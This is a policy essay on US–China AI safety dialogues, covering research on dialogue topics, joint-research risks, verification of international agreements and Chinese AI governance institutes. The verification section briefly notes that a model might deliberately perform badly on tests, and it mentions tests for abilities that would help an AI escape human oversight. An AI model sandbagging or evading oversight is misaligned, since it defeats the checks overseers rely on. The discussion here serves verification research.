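Some Americans doubt that such talks are in their country's interest. They fear that China gains information about American thinking and the status of a responsible partner while giving up nothing. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat now at GovAI as a fellow, has some sympathy for the doubters. Kimmel notes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past efforts have turned into "energetic airings of grievances" and that Washington is unsure what China wants. The Carnegie Endowment argues against any deal in which the United States eases its controls on advanced chips in return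 for Chinese safety commitments.

Some evidence supports the worry about status. China Daily, a state newspaper, covered the January 2025 panel in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025). The article reported at length on the areas of agreement but left out Schneider's remark that the United States had published its policies on military AI while the Americans were "still waiting" for China to do the same.

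Agreements from such talks may also fail when a government needs them. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne also cites, notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. A new hotline for AI incidents would have the same problem, and an automated cyberattack could be over in minutes.

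The usual reply is that the Americans also learn from the dialogue, and Schneider's complaint supports this. Because China publishes less about its military plans, an American has more to gain from hearing a Chinese expert explain them. The scenarios the Chinese team writes also give some idea of what it considers most dangerous. An American official planning negotiations would want to know about a change Shanahan described to NPR. He had recently noticed that his Chinese counterparts now admit China is behind in some areas but think AI too important not to discuss.

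The Americans also seem to reveal little sensitive information in their written work. Their glossary relies mostly on public documents, many from the Pentagon. The wargames are more sensitive because they let Chinese experts watch how former American officials react under pressure. Some of this may be in America's interest, because a rival that understands how Washington would respond to an accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack. The Chinese players may be less candid, especially because CISS also does commissioned research for Chinese ministries.

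The dialogue has not restrained China, as critics complain, but unofficial talks cannot restrain anyone, and the nuclear statement requires equally little of the United States. A better reason for concern is that the United States has no single office to handle the information the dialogue produces. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI and also handles nuclear weapons, so it is an obvious place to send a report from CISS. In the United States, according to AsiaOne, the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI. A report from Brookings may reach all three without anyone having the job of acting on it.

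## Research on what the United States and China could agree to discuss

The government talks of May 2024 went badly partly because the two delegations had come to discuss different things. In 2025, researchers at Oxford and several partner institutions published three studies that could help negotiators choose an agenda. They looked for concerns the two countries already share, asked which kinds of joint research are safe for rivals, and worked out which AI commitments other states could verify.

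Many of the same people worked on these studies. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, led the study of shared concerns and was co-first author of the study on joint research. Ben Harack and Robert Trager, who had proposed certifying countries' AI rules, contributed to that second study and led the report on checking promises.

### From 44 documents to four recommendations

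Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, compared what governments and companies in the two countries had published about AI. This policy paper came out in January 2025. The same eight researchers published an academic version in May, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They worked in five steps:

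1. They collected 44 policy documents and read them in the original languages.
2. They picked out 430 quotations and labelled each by the risk it described or the way of governing AI it supported. For the labels they adapted AGORA, an archive that sorts AI laws and policies by subject.
3. They compared the two countries' quotations on each topic and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak.
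4. They set aside topics that were too sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes.
5. They decided who should discuss the remaining topics.

The overlap was strong or moderate on several subjects, including worries about opaque or unreliable AI systems and support for giving many groups a say in governance. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss national security issues, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping those capabilities from non-state actors. They also recommended that governments and companies work on technical standards for reliability and for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. In their view, industry groups should involve Chinese companies, particularly in work on showing where content came from, and unofficial dialogues should take up newer ideas about safety.

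The recommendation on dangerous capabilities illustrates the method. Both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious harm. President Biden's 2023 executive order had placed obligations on developers of models that could, for example, make it easier to acquire biological weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks. In China, several leading developers had signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a think tank under the industry ministry. These texts suggest that people in both countries worry about what a model might enable someone to do, but not that they would use the same tests.

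The topic then had to pass the fourth step. It is sensitive because a good test of hacking ability may draw on secret knowledge of how to hack. Siddiqui and colleagues kept it anyway and assigned it to Track I, presumably because officials can decide how much to reveal. Whether a topic is too sensitive is therefore a matter of judgement, and another team could have decided differently.

The policy paper was also unlucky in its timing, as it is dated 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, note that agencies had already finished most of the tasks in the order, but that every policy made under it now faced review. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear weapons programme. Some common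 ground may well have survived in company policies and technical standards, but researchers had to work out the American government's position afresh.

### A shared concern is not a bargain

Even up-to-date documents show only what governments and companies are willing to say in public. Negotiators also need to know what each government would give up and what it would want in return.

In a made-up example, both governments sincerely support the reporting of AI incidents. Each would gain 4 points from hearing about the other's incidents but lose 5 from revealing its own, so an exchange of reports would leave both 1 point worse off and neither would agree to it. Washington also wants early warning of Chinese military exercises with AI, which Beijing has never mentioned, and Beijing wants help with testing models, which Washington has never offered. Each would gain 6 points from having its request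 met and lose 3 from meeting the other's, so a swap would leave both 3 points better off. A comparison of their documents would identify incident reporting as common ground but miss this possible swap.

In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the United Nations, and the United States later supported a Chinese one on closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries. The two countries also held talks in Geneva between the two resolutions, but these failed. According to Camp and Bachman, the United States criticised China's "misuse of AI" in its summary of the talks, while China criticised American "restrictions and pressures" in its own. Neither country gave up much by supporting the other's resolution, but the export controls that Beijing probably had in mind mattered a great deal to both.

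Public positions can also make a deal look less likely than it is. In November 2023 China declined to sign an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. A year later it agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was much narrower, but the earlier refusal gave little reason to expect it.

These are limits of the method more than mistakes by the researchers, who describe their study as looking at dialogue topics "from one specific angle". They wanted subjects on which talks could make progress, and shared concerns are a sensible place to start because two delegations that disagree about everything on the agenda are likely to spend the meeting complaining. A review of documents also takes few resources, and other researchers can repeat it when policies change.

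Researchers could instead study bargains by asking former officials from both countries to choose between packages. One package might offer notice of serious incidents within 24 hours in return for help with testing, while another might offer the same notice for nothing in return. The officials' choices would only approximate what a government would do, but they would reveal some of the trade-offs that policy documents leave out. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue already brings such people together.

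### How joint research can harm a participant

Governments can share a concern and still have good reasons not to work on it together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which joint safety research could harm a country that takes part:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in ways that are dangerous.
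- It could help a rival's AI more than the country's own.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid.
- It could give a rival the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a way into shared software.

They then judged four areas of research against these risks. Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system or its hardware is true. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software. Evaluations test what a model can do or how safe it is.

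| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Extra help for a rival | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Often avoidable | A real concern with inspections and chip design | Hidden flaws could let a cheat pass |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | No direct route, though states may tilt standards their way |
| Infrastructure | Possible | Less likely, because all partners can use it | Possible if it builds on national systems | High |
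| Evaluations | Only indirectly | A concern for dangerous abilities | Depends on the subject | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Cooperation on protocols is easier because the partners mainly write down what they already know. Sharing computers is riskier because people can use them for almost anything, including building harmful systems.

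Verification and evaluation carry different risks. An evaluator tries to find out something new, such as whether a model can attack a computer network. Doing this properly requires getting the model's best performance, and the methods for doing so can be useful in themselves. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. A verifier only has to confirm an existing claim, such as one about how much computing power went into training a model.

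This makes it possible to limit what the verifier sees. Bucknall and colleagues compare this approach to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory to observe military activity. Their aircraft carried only certified sensors, with a resolution fixed in advance, so each government knew roughly what the others would learn. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists also worked together on methods of checking nuclear tests, which helped arms control talks progress.

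The good rating for verification is still a little too high. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre would also see its security systems, and a country that helped design the checking equipment could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in public and paying people to find flaws in it. That might work for software, but governments would probably be more reluctant to publish the details of their chips.

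The paper also acknowledges that it does not compare the benefits of the four areas. An area can therefore rate well because cooperation in it achieves very little. For example, writing down what is already widely known carries little risk but may not improve safety much.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious about technical work. Its main example is the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union because it wanted Soviet weapons to be secure too. It did not share the technology with Pakistan, partly because officials feared Pakistan would then feel safe enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Safer AI could have the same effect if it led an army to put AI into more of its weapons.

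RAND prefers subjects such as incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. It notes that China's three existing regulations on AI all require some form of incident reporting, so American officials could learn from Chinese experience. Critics usually worry about knowledge flowing the other way, from the United States to China. One objection to this worry is that Chinese researchers will discover most safety techniques anyway. RAND answers that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress became much faster.

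These warnings complicate the recommendation that governments discuss dangerous capabilities. A rival training a model to hack could use a detailed test of hacking ability to check whether the training was working. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, suggest that participants in unofficial talks could discuss the rules for testing but share technical details only about certain tests, such as those for abilities that would help an AI system escape human oversight. Officials could likewise agree which abilities require a test and who must see the results, while keeping the test questions secret.

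### What one state would need to check

If two governments agreed to test their most powerful models, each would want proof that the other was doing so. Each would need to know whether the other had declared all its large data centres, what those centres had computed, and whether the tested model was the one in use. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), an inspector standing next to a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools, so visiting a data centre would not be enough.

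*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which agreements states could verify compliance with. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can spread the training of a model across many small data centres, better algorithms will quickly produce more capable AI from the same hardware, armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover even that work.

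| Agreement | Can states check it today? | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
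| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States can already use satellites and intelligence agencies to find large buildings and power lines in each other's territory without permission, which makes an undeclared data centre harder to hide. These methods cannot reliably show what the computers inside are doing, so any detailed check requires the other country's help.

One option is to build checks into AI chips. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. But new features would take years to spread. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, either, so a rival could never be sure that the chip did nothing else in secret. Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices, such as ones on the cables that connect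 the chips. These could use older, simpler technology that both countries can inspect, and might take only months to design and build.

States could combine these tools to check a model without seeing it. Suppose China wanted to show the United States that one of its models had passed an agreed test:

1. Experts from both countries inspect the hardware in the Chinese data centre and keep monitoring it.
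2. While the centre works, its chips or network devices produce a short code for each piece of data. The code does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them later.
3. China gives these codes to the United States and keeps the data.
4. Later, China sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both countries helped to build and secure. The United States sends its secret test questions there.
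5. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the codes, runs the test and releases only the result.

The United States could test a Chinese model without revealing its test questions, and China would not have to hand over the model. China could test an American model on the same terms.

If an automatic check gave an unclear answer, a human expert might have to look at the data. This creates a further security risk, because the expert would remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues suggest barring such experts from working for governments or AI companies for some years. In extreme cases, an expert might have to live in isolation for years, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations. They also mention signalling the result with a flag visible from outside the building.

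### What is still missing

Nobody has built the neutral data centre, and Harack and colleagues are not fully sure that anyone can. Both countries would need to watch it constantly, but every camera and cable they used to do so could also leak secrets. They would also have to agree on a location and on who could destroy the equipment if the agreement collapsed.

The network devices do not exist yet either. Confidential computing does, but nobody knows whether it would withstand an attack by a major intelligence agency with access to the machines. The tests could also miss some of a model's abilities, because the model might deliberately perform badly or a developer might hide an ability behind a password. China would also want proof that the American test questions were checking for compliance and not extracting something valuable.

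Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a stronger and wider system would take one to three years of intense work. Both estimates assume that governments want the system enough to pay for it, which seems more doubtful than the engineering. A separate report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), notes that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through export controls and very strong cybersecurity. An American official who believes this has little reason to let Chinese inspectors into a data centre.

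That report also shows how much the options for an agreement depend on safety research. It suggests that states would ideally approve a potentially dangerous model on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The science is not ready for that, so the report mostly considers limits on the computing power used in training. Such a limit would be easier for states to check, but it is a crude substitute because a model's size does not reliably indicate how dangerous it is.

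Harack and colleagues go further on bargaining than the comparison of documents does. They list choices that negotiators could trade against each other, such as how certain each state must be that the other is complying, how soon after an event it may check, where the equipment should be and whether weaker chips should be exempt. For example, a military that refused to open its records immediately might accept a check several years later. They argue that with so many things to adjust, there is a good chance that some combination would suit everyone. This is a reasonable argument about bargaining in general, but they did not investigate which combination Washington or Beijing would accept.

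### Military AI or misuse by outsiders?

Outside experts disagree about where to begin. Camp and Bachman recommend official talks on military AI. They reason that the Trump administration does not want rules that burden American companies, so talks about weapons would meet less resistance than talks about commercial models. They also point to the nuclear agreement as evidence that progress on narrow military questions is possible.

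AI-enabled weapons are the hardest item to check on Harack and colleagues' list, partly because of the fear of spying that Colin Kahl described. Rules for data centres should become much easier to check, but they would apply mainly to the companies that Washington wants to protect. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a subject that politicians will discuss and one on which they could check compliance. Kahl favours warnings before exercises, which avoid this choice but restrict less.

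Camp and Bachman agree with Siddiqui and colleagues that companies should be more involved. They write that most unofficial talks bring together people with foreign policy or military backgrounds, and they want more engineers and scientists to take part. They suggest American national laboratories as hosts, including their own, Sandia, which has a long record in this kind of science diplomacy but would also gain from the work.

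None of the three studies lists an author at a Chinese institution, so their account of what China might accept comes largely from outside the country. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese institute, prefers a different starting point for the renewed government talks. It considers the prevention of misuse by non-state actors "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation", which matches one of Siddiqui and colleagues' recommendations to governments. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?") (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

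Misuse by outsiders has an advantage over arms control as a topic for talks, because neither government wants terrorists to have a powerful hacking tool. Each would have some reason to keep its promises even if the other could not check. But the two governments could agree on the danger and still disagree about how to share the burden of preventing it. Camp and Bachman note that the Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download, study and modify its R1 model, while most comparable American models are closed. A ban on releasing dangerous models in this way would probably hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, and Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return.

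The Oxford studies probably did not put misuse on the agenda. Brookings had already raised similar dangers in April 2024, and a month later Guest and Williams proposed exploring joint efforts to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Siddiqui and colleagues may, however, have given officials better evidence that the two countries shared this concern.

The researchers have at least had access to international bodies to discuss verification. The ITU reports that Trager led a series of discussions on it at the 2025 AI for Good summit. The proposals there included mandatory model cards, which are short documents in which developers describe their systems. These are useful but much less ambitious than a neutral data centre, since a developer can write something false on a card. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has also published a brief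 on how to verify claims about frontier AI. The idea has therefore reached the UN, though other researchers were working on it too. No government has agreed to let a rival check its models.

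## Chinese university institutes and their closeness to the state

None of the Oxford studies had an author at a Chinese institution, although several Chinese universities have institutes that do similar work. These institutes advise ministries, host foreign delegations and send scholars to unofficial talks. They also answer to the state in a way their Western partners do not. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that university presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals.

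### Tsinghua, Fudan and Tongji

Tsinghua University in Beijing approved its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) in April 2020. According to its *Overview*, the institute aims to increase Tsinghua's influence on policy and to give "intellectual support" to China's part in global AI governance. AIGI, by comparison, advertises its influence on several governments. I-AIIG has partnerships with Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the ITU, and wrote a draft report with the technology company Alibaba on China's approach to AI governance, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*.

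The institute's head, Xue Lan, specialises in science policy. He is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, according to Risk Sciences' *Lan Xue*. He also sits on a UN committee of experts on public administration and runs a master's programme at Tsinghua in which about 80% of students come from abroad.

CISS, Tsinghua's other institute in this field, was founded in November 2018 and is best known abroad for its dialogue with Brookings. It runs a similar dialogue between China and Europe with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. CISS's profile of its AI programme lists research commissions from the foreign, science and finance ministries. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, is also a vice-dean of I-AIIG.

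The newest centre is Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) in Shanghai. It opened in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, with support from the city government. Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025) names the university's president as the centre's head. The centre concentrates on training and policy advice for poorer countries, according to CGAIG's *Overview*. In July 2026 it became a founding member of a UN-promoted network for building AI capacity, and Xinhua's *China Attends Launch of Global AI Capacity Development Network* (2026) reported that a Chinese diplomat in Geneva congratulated it at the launch. The Chinese government also asked the UN's scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, so the centre's work fits Chinese foreign policy very closely.

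Tongji University, also in Shanghai, leads a centre on the social governance of AI, set up in 2022 with the city's education commission. The centre studies legal and ethical problems and, according to Tongji's *Shanghai Collaborative Innovation Center of AI Social Governance is Officially Established* (2022), concentrates on national strategic needs and Shanghai's key industries. Tongji's best-known scholar in AI diplomacy is probably Lu Chuanying, who signed the Oxford memo on the AI summits.

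These universities often publish alongside government bodies. Tongji and Fudan were among 15 institutions behind the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024). The others included a police university and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

### How advice travels upward

Chinese academics can send advice to leaders without going through each layer of the bureaucracy. They write an internal reference report, or *neican*, which only officials may read. The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* describes universities, think tanks and news organisations as sources of these reports. Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter?* explains how the Party handles a related kind, the consultative report:

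1. The writer briefly describes a problem, suggests solutions and identifies who could act on them.
2. An approved institution submits the report to the Party's Central General Office, which receives such material every day.
3. The office selects and combines reports for classified journals that circulate among top officials.
4. A leader who wants action writes an instruction, called a *pishi*, in response.

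A *pishi* (a leader's written comment) on a report about AI would be near-conclusive evidence of influence in process tracing, because it would show that the leader had read the advice and acted on it. But the journals that carry these reports are classified, so outsiders cannot tell which professors' reports change policy and which are never selected.

Scholars also advise through committees, which leave more public evidence. Xue chaired a science ministry advisory body that produced ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI always under human control. This is a clear case of the state taking up academic advice, although Xue, like Balaraman Ravindran in India, was writing for a ministry that had chosen him.

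Academics' most direct route to China's leaders is a briefing for the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed them on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor AI, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), Zheng said in public three months later that humans might be unable to predict or control AI in charge of its own training. It is not known whether he had told the Politburo the same thing.

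### The making of a Chinese safety institute

China attended the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, but had no such institute itself. By November 2024 ten governments had formed an international network of these institutes without China, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the network's first meetings in San Francisco.

Several prominent scientists wanted China to have an AI safety institute. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua, called for one at a conference in July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. That month the Party's leadership adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups then seem to have competed to become the national institute. New organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese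 safety institute. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had announced his own safety network in June 2024, and he later led a municipal institute in Beijing.

None of these rivals won outright. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit, which I-AIIG hosted with a Shanghai research institute. It has eight members:

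- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking;
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works;
- three AI research institutes, namely the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- two bodies under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member. It has little record in AI safety, but it coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the Chinese semiconductor association, and does testing for the military industry. CCID may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industry's interests, they suggested. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted that Zeng's municipal institute was missing from the list.

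CnAISDA, whose contact address is at Tsinghua, calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition spared the government from choosing among competing institutions. Another plausible reason is that it allowed China to join international discussions without creating a regulator that might slow its own companies. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* offers a less flattering explanation, that Chinese research institutions lacked a leader on safety and the government had not fully decided what it wanted. These explanations are compatible, since an undecided government has good reason to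 put all the candidates in one association. Canada, France and India had also spread the work across existing organisations.

The association's name suits two audiences. In English, "safety" comes before "development", while in Chinese the order is reversed. (Yaqi Li's essay for China Focus translates the Chinese name literally, as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network.)

### What the association has done since

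CnAISDA's first big event after Paris was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The conference had never before devoted one of its main sessions to safety. Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said at the session that institutions had founded the association "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before.

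At the same session, CAICT released a new version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made in December 2024. The new version adds a promise to take part in international discussions of AI safety, and five more companies signed it. It mentions risks in "frontier fields" without defining them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, was absent from this second round.

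The association was less visible at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, China sent a smaller delegation and made fewer announcements than at the Paris summit, possibly in part because of the Chinese New Year holiday.

In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed evening meeting in Shanghai on testing frontier models and protecting critical infrastructure. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that more than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and delegates from Britain, the United States, India and elsewhere. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated safety tests. The account describes CnAISDA as "representing China", and no Western academic centre could describe itself as representing its own country.

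These events show that CnAISDA gives its members good access to foreigners and at least some access to officials. There is less evidence that it has changed Chinese policy. Singer and colleagues think its leading experts may be influencing Xi Jinping, and cite the concern he and other leaders have expressed about AI risks. But the Party adopted its goal of supervising AI safety seven months before CnAISDA launched, so the association cannot have prompted that interest. Its individual members may have, since several had warned about severe risks for years. As of mid-2025, their warnings had not led to rigorous safety tests of China's most advanced models.

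### The debate around the Beijing summit

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start official talks on AI. Chinese scholars generally supported talks but disagreed about how ambitious they should be. Concordia AI's newsletter collected several of their articles from the days around the meeting in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

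Xiao Qian called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred a short agenda of subjects on which both countries clearly face the same danger. For example, experts could compare methods of testing models or run parallel exercises for an AI emergency.

Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao proposed a longer list in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026). He suggested that China and the United States ask Britain, France and Russia to join the promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, and then consider extending it to other powerful weapons. He also wanted joint work on unemployment, disaster forecasting, farming and education. Many of these subjects are less sensitive than weapons, so they would be easier to start on, but they would also give officials many more opportunities to hold talks without reaching agreement.

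Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, was more concerned with the terms of cooperation. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessment systems that the United States had designed alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. In her view, global governance must include poorer countries, not just a few technological powers.

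The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank, took nearly the opposite position on leadership. It argued in its essay that only China and the United States had the resources and influence to lead other countries to an effective system. Sun took a position between the two. He thought no system could work without both countries but rejected the idea of a "G2" that would run AI governance for everyone else.

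They also disagree about how powerful AI will soon become. Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference that humans would "be eliminated" if they did nothing about the risks. Lu Chuanying, speaking in Shanghai shortly before the Beijing summit, said forecasts of artificial general intelligence were mostly too optimistic. *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition* (Lu 2026) calls for governments to guide the direction of research. The official talks should probably start with loss of control if Yao is right, but if Lu is right, negotiators have more time and accidents with existing systems are the more urgent problem.

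Xue's emphasis varies with the occasion. On 30 April he took part in a panel on existential risks from AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) records his argument that the story of a US–China AI race is inaccurate and that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". In remarks at a Tsinghua conference, later published in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), he doubted that better models would bring social benefits automatically. He spoke mainly about the roads, laws and insurance that had made the car useful, and suggested that AI needs similar support. The two positions are compatible, but an American who heard only the panel would get an incomplete idea of his priorities.

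In September, as official talks approached, Xiao (2026) criticised both governments in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, an article in the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. She wrote that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls. Beijing had called for serious technical discussions but had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda", which left the Americans to propose many of the topics. CISS republished the article on its website with a Chinese translation.

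### Can Chinese scholars speak freely?

Closeness to the state gives these scholars influence in China but makes them less trusted abroad. Li, who described this dilemma in the China Focus essay, has worked at one of these institutes, Fudan's governance centre.

*Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), a study by the German China think tank MERICS, is more severe. It concludes that room for truly independent think tanks has become "negligible" under Xi and that scholars often carry official messages into unofficial talks. Leaders want these scholars to have more influence abroad while giving them less freedom to speak. However, the study covers Chinese think tanks in general, and AI may be a partial exception if the leadership has not settled its AI policy.

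The AI scholars do more than repeat an official line. They disagree in public about whether China and the United States should lead, and about how soon to expect dangerous systems. Xiao complained that Beijing lacked a clear agenda, and Xue admitted on Capitol Hill that China's system for regulating AI "still has weaknesses and problems".

This independence has limits. Xue did not say what the weaknesses were. None of the articles around the summit questioned the Party's control of information, although content that the Party considers politically sensitive has been a main concern of Chinese AI regulation. Cai's government shares her objection to American restrictions. In an article about CnAISDA's launch, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying challenged Yoshua Bengio's warnings about open models and argued that the models' transparency makes problems easier to find. She may well believe this,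 but the argument also suits a country with many of the world's leading open-model developers.

The most likely explanation is that scholars can argue about questions the leadership has left open and become more careful once it has decided. A foreign researcher would learn more from them before official talks begin than after Beijing has fixed its position. A scholar's silence on a settled question does not necessarily mean they agree with the policy.

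Influence at home, the other half of the dilemma, is less certain than Li suggests. Closeness to the state gives these scholars access, and the government took up the work of Xue's committee in 2021. But a government can listen to a scientist for years without adopting the main recommendation. Xi has praised Yao in a public letter, yet China still puts economic growth ahead of the risks Yao warns about.

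### Donors and former officials in America

American participants in these dialogues also face outside pressure. Much of their funding comes from foundations concerned about AI safety, so a researcher who came to think the danger was exaggerated might find it harder to get the next grant. Former officials often lead the American teams, and some may hope to return to government.

The Chinese and American sides of a dialogue can look similar. In one case, both included people with reasons to protect a government or an industry. *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (Tencent News, 2025) describes a video meeting on AI risks that the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs held in February 2025. The Chinese delegation included Xue and Zeng, along with a former ambassador to Washington and a senior vice president of the technology company Baidu. Former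 US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie led the Americans.

Chinese scholars face stronger pressure from the state than American scholars do from donors. An American scholar who loses one donor can look for another, and can publish harsh criticism of the president in the meantime. A Chinese scholar cannot replace the state, which supervises the university and controls access to officials. American teams can be one-sided because donors and organisers choose people who already share a concern, but their members have more freedom to say when this happens.

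Foreign partners can reduce the problem by choosing joint work whose results they can check. If Tsinghua publishes a safety test with its data and methods, a laboratory in Montréal can repeat it, so it matters little how freely the Tsinghua researchers can speak. Yao similarly said in Shanghai that reproducible evaluations build trust. A co-author's account of what Beijing would accept in a negotiation is much harder to check, though the co-author may still be useful as a messenger, as the controlled Pugwash delegates were.

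### Limits on contact

Both governments have made it harder for these researchers to meet. The US Commerce Department has put BAAI, a founding member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations it names. A university lawyer might well advise against a joint project that involves sharing software, although the listing does not ban conversation. Members of Congress have also proposed restricting AI research with China. Singer and colleagues write that American policymakers worry about accidentally improving technology with military uses, and so have little interest in working with CnAISDA.

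Other governments have been more willing to engage. Singapore has worked with BAAI on adversarial testing, and the British safety institute has approached Chinese organisations. Congress is also divided, since a senator invited Xue and Zeng to speak in Washington.

In early 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Timsina (2025) summarised in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. GZERO (2025) noted that this was a warning and not a formal ban, though the difference may not matter much to a scientist whose university depends on the state.

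Xiao wrote in September 2026 that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet directly had become "increasingly limited". She wanted them to be able to discuss technical questions without worrying that this would make future travel harder. She did not say which government might restrict their travel, but a Chinese researcher could have reason to worry about both, because attending a workshop in California requires an American visa and approval from an employer in China.

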